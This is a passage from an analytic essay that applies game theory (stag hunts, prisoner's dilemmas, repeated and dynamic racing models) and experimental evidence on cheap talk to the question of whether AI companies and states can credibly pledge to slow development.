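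*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, by contrast, that a shared catastrophe deters nobody. The harm enters every player's payoff equally and cancels out when a player decides whether to move first, so a rational player may deploy even when it expects to lose by doing so. In the RAND model the harm, c, also cancels out, but only when the rival accelerates, which is why P − S is 16 for every value of c. If both players hold back, nobody suffers c. A company that is certain someone will build the dangerous system anyway cannot reach that outcome, so the paper's pessimistic result applies to it.

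*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also finds that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. It argues that acceleration leaves everyone worse off because catastrophe would spare nobody, nobody knows who will win, and even a decisive lead may not last. These are good reasons to think R exceeds P. But the first and third reasons also lower T, because a lone racer would suffer the catastrophe too and would gain less from a temporary lead. If they lower T below R, universal acceleration is no longer the only equilibrium.

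### Leaders and laggards

Real rivals seldom have equal odds of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one that compete for superintelligence. Each can race or pause. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe with probability 15 per cent, while one that pauses and wins causes none. The paper takes the 15 per cent figure from surveys of experts and treats it as uncertain. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe harms both states by an amount C, which can be much larger than 1.

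They plot four regions: both states race, both pause, either of those outcomes can happen (the stag hunt, which they call Trust), or the leader pauses while the laggard races (Subversion). In a winner-take-all contest where the states are fairly sure what it takes to win, their threshold formulas give the following boundaries for C.

| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Both race | Stag hunt | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
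|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The range in which the game is a stag hunt narrows as the gap widens, and it vanishes once the leader's chance passes about 79 per cent. Past that point, either the laggard races whatever anyone promises or both states pause without needing a promise. Talk should therefore matter little when one state is far ahead, but it can matter a great deal between near equals, even though T exceeds P in this model too. Roussel and colleagues also find that the cost needed for a pause falls when the winner takes less or when the route to superintelligence is less certain. Doubling their measure of uncertainty lowers the boundary at equal odds from 1.6 to 0.8.

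In their formulas, two pausing states still compete, and the leader wins 73 or 88 per cent of the time. Their pause is closer to what Amodei calls pacing than to a halt. In the essay's model, a pause means nobody wins anything, which reverses who is harder to persuade. If one side in that model has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race, q is 20 per cent and D is nine times W, the favourite must be 53 per cent sure that its rival will also stop before it does so itself. The underdog need only be 32 per cent sure, because the favourite gives up more by letting the other build alone. A leading company should therefore be more reluctant than a trailing one to halt, but less reluctant to accept a slower pace that preserves its lead.

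Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly perceive a high C. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, as well as polls showing public worry and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times worse than losing the race. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and later called for a ban on superintelligence.

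### Differing beliefs, lesser prizes and companies

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger alike. If one believes c is 40 and the other believes it is 10, the sceptic always accelerates, so the worried country does too. If the worried country is unsure whether its rival is a sceptic, it accelerates when it puts the probability above 60 per cent, or above 20 per cent if it believes c is 20.

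Belief is also central to *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post that calls the race a permanent prisoner's dilemma. It argues that overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a stag hunt once the fish run out, because everyone can see the reward for defecting shrink. A lead in AI, by contrast, does not shrink with use, and a rival's safety failures are mostly invisible. The dilemma holds even if the prize is not real, as long as the racers believe in it. But the post allows an "escape hatch" if racers come to doubt that they can control what they build, which corresponds to a higher q in the essay. The post and the essay differ on what racers believe, but both would lead to the same game for a given belief.

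*Against racing to AGI* makes three kinds of argument against the claim that racing is dominant. It argues that racing increases various risks, which amounts to a higher c, and that people overestimate the rewards, which amounts to a lower g. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A one-shot game can't represent this effect, because neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Abraham and colleagues' repeated version can, and so can Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms adjust their speeds as they go.

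The value of g also depends on how much worse it is to come second. If coming second is worth 60 in the RAND example instead of 20, g falls from 16 to 8, and a catastrophe needs to be only half as bad for the game to become a stag hunt. If the second country does better than the first, because it can copy what works and avoid the first one's mistakes, accelerating gains nothing and the game is harmony. Companies selling rival models to the same customers may be closer to this case than two governments that each fear subjugation.

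But companies may also count less of the cost. The RAND model assumes that governments set the pace and companies follow. A company that chooses for itself can lose no more than its own value, and the rest of the damage falls on other people. If it counts only a quarter of a cost of 40, its c is 10 and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The exception is a catastrophe that would kill the company's own leaders and staff, so the stag hunt among companies depends more on fear of extinction than the one among states does. Roussel and colleagues add that governments are not single players either, since a ruling party facing an election may prefer policies that look good in the short run.

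### Earlier models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the model that most later ones start from. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another's progress, because they then take more risks. By contrast, information about a rival's motives stops the spiral of suspicion in Baliga and Sjöström's model. According to Roussel and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice* has no stag hunt because its teams choose safety on a continuous scale and because catastrophe in the model is never worse than losing outright to a rival.

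*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* moved the discussion from anonymous teams to companies. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation likelier: more trust that others will cooperate (p), more value in mutual cooperation (R), less to lose from cooperating alone (S), less to gain from exploiting a cooperator (T) and a worse outcome when everyone defects (P). Each favours cooperation if the others stay fixed. In the later models they do not, because a larger A − B raises both the gain from exploiting a cooperator and the loss from cooperating alone. Askell and colleagues left open how a race between companies differs from one led by governments.

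Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2024 that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the argument, racing makes great-power conflict and loss of control so likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. The argument holds only if the danger grows faster than the prize, because a superintelligence powerful enough to make losing control of it ruinous is also worth more to whoever controls it. Multiplying A, B and c in the RAND example by ten changes neither the game nor the critical probability.

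### More than two rivals

The RAND payoffs extend to several companies if any one of them can cause the catastrophe by accelerating. As in the earlier example of the five American companies, each must then be confident enough that all its rivals will hold back. With the gain at 16 and c at 40, each of four independent rivals must be about 80 per cent likely to hold back, since 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.4. With c at 20, each must be about 95 per cent likely. If the four watch one another and move together, the requirement falls towards that for a single rival, which is 40 per cent with c at 40 and 80 per cent with c at 20. A joint announcement could help by linking the companies' choices, even if it made no single company more trustworthy.

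The game is a stag hunt because a single accelerating company is assumed to be enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose it took two. Any company sure that the other four would hold back could then gain 16 by accelerating and lose nothing, so universal restraint would not be an equilibrium. If instead each racer added 8 to the loss, for a total of 40 when all five race, each company would gain 16 and lose 8 by racing, and the five would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

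A developer outside the arrangement also weakens the stag hunt. Suppose a company or country that has promised nothing will cause the same catastrophe with probability r even if everyone else holds back. Restraint then saves only (1 − r) × c. With c = 20, the game among the others becomes a prisoner's dilemma once r passes 20 per cent. With c = 40, r must pass 60 per cent, but even an r of 25 per cent raises the critical probability from 40 to 53 per cent for a pair of companies, and from 80 to about 85 per cent for each of four independent rivals. American companies that expect Chinese or open-weight developers to carry on regardless could therefore move from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma without changing their view of the danger or of one another.

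## Models in which the race unfolds over time

The one-shot models leave out the retaliation that companies can threaten because they compete again with each new AI system. That threat can make a promise worth keeping even in a rivalry that would be a prisoner's dilemma if it happened only once.

### Repeating a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two laboratories play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, and after each round there is a 50 per cent chance of another. They will play two rounds on average. Each chooses either to always defect or to play a grim trigger, which means cooperating until its rival defects and then defecting forever.

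The game lasts two rounds on average. If both laboratories follow the trigger plan, each gets 4 per round, for an average total of 8. If both always defect, each gets 2 per round, for an average total of 4. If one always defects and the other follows the trigger plan, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 7. The other gets 0 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 2.

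| Average totals | B cooperates until betrayed | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates until betrayed** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| **A always defects** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt, with R = 8, T = 7, P = 4 and S = 2. Its critical probability is 2/3, so a laboratory should start by cooperating only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is following the trigger plan.

In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) does the same calculation with slightly different payoffs and traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that the Foole has mistaken which game he is in, because nobody who understands what he did will deal with him again. Skyrms points out that this argument works only on someone who believes that the others are not fools themselves. In his view,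 repetition replaces the prisoner's dilemma's problem of cooperation with the stag hunt's rather than solving it.

How much repetition helps depends on the chance of another round. With these payoffs, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below (T − R) / (T − P), which is one in three. As the chance rises from 40 to 60 to 90 per cent, the critical probability falls from 86 to 50 to 11 per cent. But whatever the chance, a laboratory that always defects gets 3 more in total if its rival trusts it than if its rival also defects. When the chance is above one in three, the repeated game is therefore Aumann's stag hunt, and his objection applies to promises made in it.

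Repetition can sustain cooperation only if nobody knows which round is the last. Abraham and colleagues explain that players who know the number of rounds will defect in the last one, since no retaliation can follow. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. The online essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts* adds that a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually has several cooperative equilibria, some of which suit one player better than the other. If each player insists on its own favourite and punishes anything else, they can end up defecting forever even though both wanted to cooperate.

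### A race that can end in any round

Abraham and colleagues think an ordinary repeated game misses a central feature of AGI development, because AGI arrives only once and its arrival ends the game. In their second model, the two countries choose their paces again in every round. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, here called h, whatever paces they choose. If it arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot model. If not, they collect an interim return on their investment and play again.

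Suppose first that the interim returns are zero. In the one-shot example, a country that accelerated while its rival held back gained 16 and incurred c, the loss from a possible catastrophe. If the rival follows a grim trigger, the accelerating country is ahead for only one round and gains 16 only if AGI arrives in that round, so its expected gain is 16h. After that round both countries accelerate, and the loss c applies whenever AGI arrives, so the expected loss is still c. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when c exceeds 16h, and the critical probability is 16h / c.

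With c = 10 the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma, but the repeated game is a stag hunt if h is below 62.5 per cent. Its critical probability rises from 16 per cent when h is 10 per cent to 80 per cent when h is 50 per cent. A decisive finish therefore weakens the effect of repetition, because a country that wins in the round it cheats never faces retaliation.

The length of a round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each month, it has a 14 per cent chance of arriving within three months and 46 per cent within a year. With c still at 10, a country that can respond within three months needs to be only 23 per cent sure of its rival, while one that takes a year needs to be 74 per cent sure. Abraham and colleagues make the related point that punishment can deter cheating only if countries can detect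 it.

They assume that h stays constant but acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries know that AGI will arrive by a certain round at the latest, then with c = 10 both accelerate in that round whatever has happened before. Neither can therefore threaten to accelerate as a punishment, and restraint unravels back to the first round. With c = 20 it need not unravel, because holding back is an equilibrium even in the one-shot game. A pact that depends on the threat of retaliation is therefore in most danger when the countries can see that the race is about to end, while one that depends on fear of catastrophe can last.

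Payoffs earned before AGI arrives can also undermine restraint. Suppose h is 10 per cent, so that nine rounds pass on average before AGI arrives, and each country earns 1 more per round if both accelerate than if both hold back. Those extra earnings add up to 9 on average, which nearly cancels a catastrophe loss of 10, and the grim trigger no longer sustains restraint. If restraint instead earns more than racing in the meantime, for example because customers prefer safer products, it can survive even a large prize, provided AGI is far enough away. Companies probably resemble the first case more, since a faster developer can sell better models long before anyone builds AGI.

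### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets a firm build up a lead by racing for longer, which Abraham and colleagues' model does not. Each of the two firms has a capability equal to the sum of its past speeds, which range from zero (pausing) to one (racing). The safety threshold advances at a speed g between zero and one. (In the one-shot models, g stood for the gain from racing.) There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a probability of disaster per unit of time, which rises or stays the same as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold.

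A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and that is the only harm they take into account. Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so a firm that is behind adds no danger. During a pause, a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α times its own speed and shrinks at rate β times its rival's speed. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and the speed of safety is g = 0.5. Each firm's profit then grows at rate 1 if both race and at rate 0.5 if both pace at the speed of safety. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, so if they start level on the threshold and pace forever, each is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current rate of profit.

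If they race instead, the hazard changes as they move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this path by its effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the changing hazard does. Racing forever from the threshold is then worth 1 / (2 + λ) to each firm.

### Three regions

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level on the threshold move along with it, and a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Which of these strategies are equilibria depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1.0 in the example.

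| Effective hazard | Example | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. Below this cutoff, a firm that races gets at least the value of mutual racing whatever its rival does, and that value is higher than the value of pacing. This region is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms are better off when both race. With a constant hazard of 0.3, two firms that race forever will eventually suffer a disaster, after 3.3 units of time on average, but the extra profit they earn before then is worth more to them than what they lose afterwards.

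Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but a firm that expects its rival always to race does best to race too. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth in profit that a firm gives up by pacing when its rival's speed is fixed. Above it, a firm that is ahead and on the threshold does better to pace for a while, even if it is sure its rival will never slow down, because the danger disappears while the rival remains behind. Always racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

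The threat of retaliation does not enlarge the range in which firms can pace. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that respond to the whole history of play. They prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, these firms can sustain permanent pacing only if each prefers it to permanent racing at every level of capability they will reach. When that condition holds, a grim trigger, in which both pace until one stops pacing and then both race forever, is enough to sustain it. With the profits in the example, the condition is again that the effective hazard is at least 0.5. If firms are patient enough, some equilibria in the middle region are worth more to both than pacing. The firms take turns at risky development in these equilibria, so they may also have to agree on who goes first.

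### Why a leader would let its rival catch up

Fudenberg and Koh show when the leader benefits from the pacing strategy, even though it gives up its lead. In their example the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower has a capability of 0.1. The leader slows to the speed of safety, 0.5, while the follower races at speed 1. They are level after 0.2 units of time, and from then on both pace.

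If the leader races immediately, it gets 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows down and the follower keeps racing after drawing level, it gets 0.340, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, a successful slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader risks 0.005 to gain 0.025, so slowing down is worthwhile if it thinks the follower is at least 17 per cent likely to pace once they are level. The risk is small because the leader can see what the follower does and resume racing at any time.

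A larger lead takes longer to give up and is worth more, so the leader may refuse to let its rival catch up. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, the formulas imply that a leader on the threshold will let its rival catch up only if its lead is smaller than about 0.29. With a lead of that size, it earns about 2.4 times as much profit as its rival. With a larger lead it races forever, unless the hazard is above the upper cutoff, in which case it slows down regardless of its lead. Roussel and colleagues also found a region where the leader pauses while the laggard races, but their one-shot game ends there, whereas here the pause is a step towards joint pacing.

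How far the frontier is above the threshold also matters in this model. A leader that starts above it may do best to race a little further before pausing, so that its rival catches up later. Firms that are level with each other will no longer choose to pause if they wait until they are too far above the threshold, because they would be exposed to the danger until safety caught up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they race on if safety would need more than about 0.12 units of time to catch up, a period in which the profits of two racing firms would grow by only 13 per cent.

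### Where an unenforced pledge has work to do

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot send messages, so any conclusion about pledges is an inference from the model, not one of its results. In the lowest region, a pledge to pace should change nothing, because both firms prefer the race. In the highest region, a leader has reason to slow down without any assurance. In the middle region, the firms could either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do, and a believable promise could decide which.

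The most useful promise in that region would come from the follower. The leader's slowdown is visible, but it benefits the leader only if the follower will pace once the two are level, and the leader cannot observe that in advance. A follower that keeps racing to catch up is not breaking the arrangement, so the leader should judge it by what it does after drawing level.

The model has only two firms, but because danger depends on the most capable one, a third firm that never slows down would probably add no danger while it is well behind. Once it overtook the firms that are pacing, their restraint would no longer reduce the danger. A promise between two leading American companies could therefore be worth keeping until a Chinese or open-weight developer catches up with them.

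### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Governments and companies can move the boundaries between the regions. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience each favour pacing. Faster safety progress encourages racing by making it less dangerous, since the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly. But it also reduces what a firm gives up by pacing, and they show that this second effect is at least as strong. With a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.5. When g is 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so pacing becomes possible. When g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so only pacing remains. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to distance, and does so slowly enough, racing can't be ruled out even when safety progress is almost as fast as the race.

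The model treats g as fixed from outside, but the companies do much of the safety research themselves, and a slowdown could let them move staff and computing power to it. That would make pacing more attractive than the model implies.

Patience matters only if the danger grows with distance. A patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of a race, so its effective hazard is higher. In the example, the hazard is 6.4 times the distance above the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. If the discount rate falls to 2, the effective hazard rises to about 1.12, and the firms move from the middle region to the one where only pacing is an equilibrium. Investor pressure for quick results would make a company less patient and lower its effective hazard.

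### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has always seen its rival's capability. Real companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes visible, and starts to generate profit and danger, only after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can then race for the whole lag before its rival notices, and if both race afterwards, it keeps its lead permanently.

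They find that a lag doesn't affect whether firms can pace in the lowest region, where pacing is impossible anyway, or in the highest, where it is an equilibrium however long the lag. In the middle region, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the same profits and a constant hazard, the longest lag that allows pacing is 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 for 0.8 and 0.61 for 0.9. One unit is the time in which the profits of two racing firms grow 2.7-fold. Greater patience extends the longest lag even when the hazard is constant. At a hazard of 0.9, halving the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 extends it from 0.61 to 1.41.

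The lag also determines whether the firms are playing a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm either paces until it sees its rival race or races from the start. With a hazard of 0.9, R is 0.400 and P is 0.345 at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for T, and the same reasoning yields S.

| Lag | T | S | Game | Critical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.345 | Pacing costs nothing to try | 0% |
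| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | Stag hunt | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | Stag hunt | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | Stag hunt | 94% |
| 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.262 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |

With no lag, a firm that cheats gains nothing from its rival's trust, because the rival responds at once. With any lag, T exceeds P, so every stag hunt in the table is of Aumann's kind. Hidden progress therefore makes a promise harder to believe and raises the level of trust firms need, and if the lag is long enough, the promise is worthless. The model's units do not correspond to calendar time, so the model cannot show which row describes the companies of 2026.

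Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies could do this, and name METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Such evaluators would shorten the lag only if what they learned reached the company's rivals in time for them to respond. An evaluator that reported only to the company's board would make the company safer in other ways but would not help its rivals trust it.

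Racing could remain an equilibrium even with full transparency about past development. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with any lag, racing by two equally capable firms is an equilibrium in all three regions, including the one labelled "pacing only". If a firm is certain that its equally capable rival will race regardless, holding back gives up profit without improving safety, because it does not lower the frontier. This result rests on a weaker test of equilibrium than the one used to define the three regions, since it checks only what firms do along the path they actually follow. It still suggests that a pledge could be useful above the upper cutoff if the leading companies are close in capability.

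### When stopping is final

Pacing is a reversible commitment, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a harsher choice, in which a firm develops at full speed until it stops and can never start again. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never develop beyond a certain point. Past that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either firm can end the race by stopping first, without any promise.

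If news of a stop travels slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival finds out. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second than first, so both keep racing for a while. On average they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

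They then suppose that a rival might be irrational and never stop. With an average delay of 2 units, their formulas give three results, depending on how likely a firm thinks its rival is to be rational. Below 9 per cent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 per cent, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and the chance falls further as trust grows. These thresholds are low because, in the example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

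In this model, faster news can make it harder for firms to agree to stop. At a trust of about 8 per cent, two firms can agree to stop at the same moment when the average delay in news is more than about 2.3 units. With a shorter delay, each firm does better to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Rational firms can stop reliably again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder, but in that model neither firm doubts that the other is rational, and either can resume development if the other cheats.

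Fudenberg and Koh do not model messages in this paper either. In the middle zone, a joint promise to stop on a given date could plausibly move two firms towards the better equilibrium, although an irrational rival might make the same promise. The wording would matter, because "We will stop once we have confirmed that you have stopped" is the strategy of waiting for confirmation, and if both firms follow it, neither ever stops.

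## What experiments show about talk and about racing

In Aumann's stag hunt, a player who means to defect has as much reason to promise cooperation as one who means to cooperate, so in theory the listener learns nothing from the promise. Charness tested whether real people ignore such promises. His subjects were 252 people at a university in Barcelona, nearly all undergraduates, who earned about $10 each. Most of them played ten rounds of a stag hunt with R = 90, T = 80 and P = 70, each round with a random, anonymous partner. S was 50, 10 or 0 depending on the session, so the critical probability was 67, 86 or 88 per cent.

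In some sessions, one player in each pair first filled in a slip that read "I intend to play", followed by A (defect) or B (cooperate). The partner read it, and then both players chose. Between 13 and 21 per cent of pairs cooperated without slips, depending on S, and 86 per cent cooperated with them. Senders promised to cooperate 95 per cent of the time and kept 94 per cent of those promises. In every group, partners earned more by believing the promise than they would have by defecting.

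The promises in Charness's experiment seem to have worked by changing what the senders themselves did. Senders defected in 30 of 330 pairings, or 9 per cent, whereas players defected about 65 per cent of the time when nobody could send a message. Aumann was largely right about defectors, since 19 of those 30 senders had falsely promised to cooperate. But the low rate of defection fits Farrell's reply to him, that a sender who expects to be believed does better by cooperating.

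### Promising after the decision

Farrell's reply applies only if the sender has not yet chosen. Charness had 36 people play the version with S = 10, but now the sender recorded a choice before filling in the slip, and the partner knew this. Senders still promised cooperation 82 per cent of the time, but only 57 per cent of these promises were true, and a partner needed to be 86 per cent sure of the sender's cooperation for cooperating to be the better choice. Both players cooperated in 38 per cent of pairs, compared with 88 per cent when the slip came first.

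Defectors were about as likely to have promised to cooperate in the new order (66 per cent) as in the old one (63 per cent), but the new order had more defectors, 95 out of 180 senders. The result supports treating a company's pledge differently depending on whether the company makes it before or after settling its plans.

The evidence is weaker than the number of pairings suggests, because Charness re-paired people only within groups of six. Of the six groups that chose before writing, two cooperated almost all the time, two almost never did, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. His strictest statistical test, which counts each group as one observation, distinguishes these groups from those that wrote the slip first, but not from those that had no slips.

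Charness also gave 18 people a prisoner's dilemma with T = 120, R = 90, P = 70 and S = 10. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept only 7 of their 71 promises, and their partners cooperated in 6 of those 71 cases. Both players cooperated in 2 of the 90 pairings, and 10 per cent of all choices were cooperative. Putting a promise in writing evidently did not make people feel bound by it. But Charness did not run the prisoner's dilemma without written messages, so we cannot tell from his figures whether the promises raised cooperation slightly or not at all.

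### Where talk helped less

Earlier experiments with stag hunts had found talk less reliable. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used R = 1,000, T = P = 800 and S = 0. Because T equals P, a promise in this game is self-signalling and Aumann's objection does not apply. Charness reports that in the second half of the 22 rounds, no pairs cooperated without messages, 53 per cent cooperated when one player could send a message, and 90 per cent cooperated when both could.

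Clark and colleagues compared that game with an Aumann stag hunt in which R = 1,000, T = 900, P = 700 and S = 0, and let both players send messages. Players cooperated 77 per cent of the time in Cooper's game. In Aumann's, they announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but cooperated only 42 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent without messages. When both players had announced cooperation, they followed through 96 per cent of the time in Cooper's game and 50 per cent in Aumann's. That 50 per cent is well below the critical probability in Aumann's game, 88 per cent, so players had good reason not to believe each other.

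Charness then ran both games in Barcelona, with one player in each pair sending the other a written slip. Pairs cooperated 84 per cent of the time with Clark and colleagues' payoffs and 72 per cent with Cooper's. The payoffs therefore do not explain why talk worked so much better for Charness than for Clark and colleagues. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, a written slip may be more credible than a message on a screen, or people in different places may expect different things of one another. If the number of messages is the reason, one AI company's pledge might persuade its rivals more than several pledges made at once.

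Messages in these experiments were free, whereas a real pledge usually requires its maker to give something up. In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016), players of Cooper's stag hunt chose whether to pay to send a message. Even a small price made messages much rarer, but pairs could cooperate about as often as when messages were free. The most common behaviour was to say nothing and cooperate. When a message cost more than 200, the difference between R and P, pairs mostly defected.

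Blume and colleagues explain this by what a partner would have inferred from a message. If both players expect to defect and one pays to send a message, that player can gain only by cooperating with a partner who believes it, so the partner should believe it. Since either player could end mutual defection this way, neither has reason to expect the other to defect, and neither needs to pay.

Any price above zero is enough for this argument in Cooper's game, but not in Aumann's stag hunt, where a defector gains T − P from being believed. A paid message is convincing there only if it costs more than T − P, so that defectors will not buy it, and less than R − P, so that cooperators will. With R = 4, T = 3 and P = 2, the price must be between 1 and 2. By this reasoning, a pledge that costs an AI company almost nothing reveals little about its plans.

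### Talk in a prisoner's dilemma

Talk can raise cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma too, although it should not if players care only about their own payoffs. Duffy and Feltovich ran 13 sessions of 20 people each, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Everyone played ten rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken, with a new partner in every round of a game. In some sessions, from the second round on, one player in each pair announced an intended choice through the computer. Messages raised cooperation from 22 to 40 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 61 to 84 per cent in the stag hunt.

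The rise in the stag hunt is not statistically significant, since Duffy and Feltovich ran only three sessions of that game under each condition. The share of pairs in which both players made the same choice did rise significantly, from 51 to 84 per cent. The table compares the share of all choices that were cooperative in the experiments of Duffy and Feltovich, Charness, and Clark and colleagues.

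| Experiment | Game | Critical probability | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness | Aumann's stag hunt | 67 to 88% | 35% | 91% |
| Clark and colleagues | Aumann's stag hunt | 88% | 19% | 42% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | Stag hunt with T = P | 75% | 61% | 84% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | Prisoner's dilemma | None | 22% | 40% |
| Charness | Prisoner's dilemma | None | Not tested | 10% |

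In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Players who announced that they would cooperate did so 51 per cent of the time, and those who announced defection cooperated 15 per cent of the time. The messages were therefore informative, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to lie. Partners who received a promise of cooperation cooperated 50 per cent of the time. Cooperating earned them an average of 41 points, whereas defecting would have earned them 61.

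A dislike of breaking promises could explain why the senders cooperated, but not why their partners did, since the partners had promised nothing. The partners seem to have wanted to return a favour, which made mutual cooperation worth more to them than the money alone. Farrell and Rabin had raised this possibility.

The stakes may also help explain why promises worked so much better in Pittsburgh than in Barcelona. Guilt or a penalty for breaking a promise turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt only if it exceeds T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. In Duffy and Feltovich's game, that gain was 10 points, each worth a 1 per cent chance of winning a dollar, or 10 cents on average. In Charness's it was 30 pesetas, or about 20 cents. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the size of the temptation may not be the reason.

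### Seeing what a partner did before

Duffy and Feltovich also ran sessions in which, instead of exchanging messages, one player in each pair saw what the other had chosen in the previous round against somebody else. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose to 40 per cent, the same as with messages. Players cooperated 60 per cent of the time with a partner who had just cooperated, and 21 per cent with one who had just defected.

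In the stag hunt, both players made the same choice in 67 per cent of pairs when the partner's last choice was visible, and in 84 per cent when one player could send a message with a promise. With so few sessions, this difference is not significant.

How well messages and previous choices predicted what a player did next also depended on the game. In the stag hunt, 89 per cent of messages matched the sender's next choice, compared with 80 per cent of previous choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 63 per cent for messages and 72 per cent for previous choices. An AI company's promises may therefore predict its behaviour better than its record does if the companies are in a stag hunt, but worse if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

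Duffy and Feltovich cite an experiment by Wilson and Sell (1997) with a public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to something that benefits them all. Cooperation fell when people could only talk, and also when they could only see past contributions. When they could do both, cooperation was about the same as when they could do neither.

### Promises, personal contact and group size

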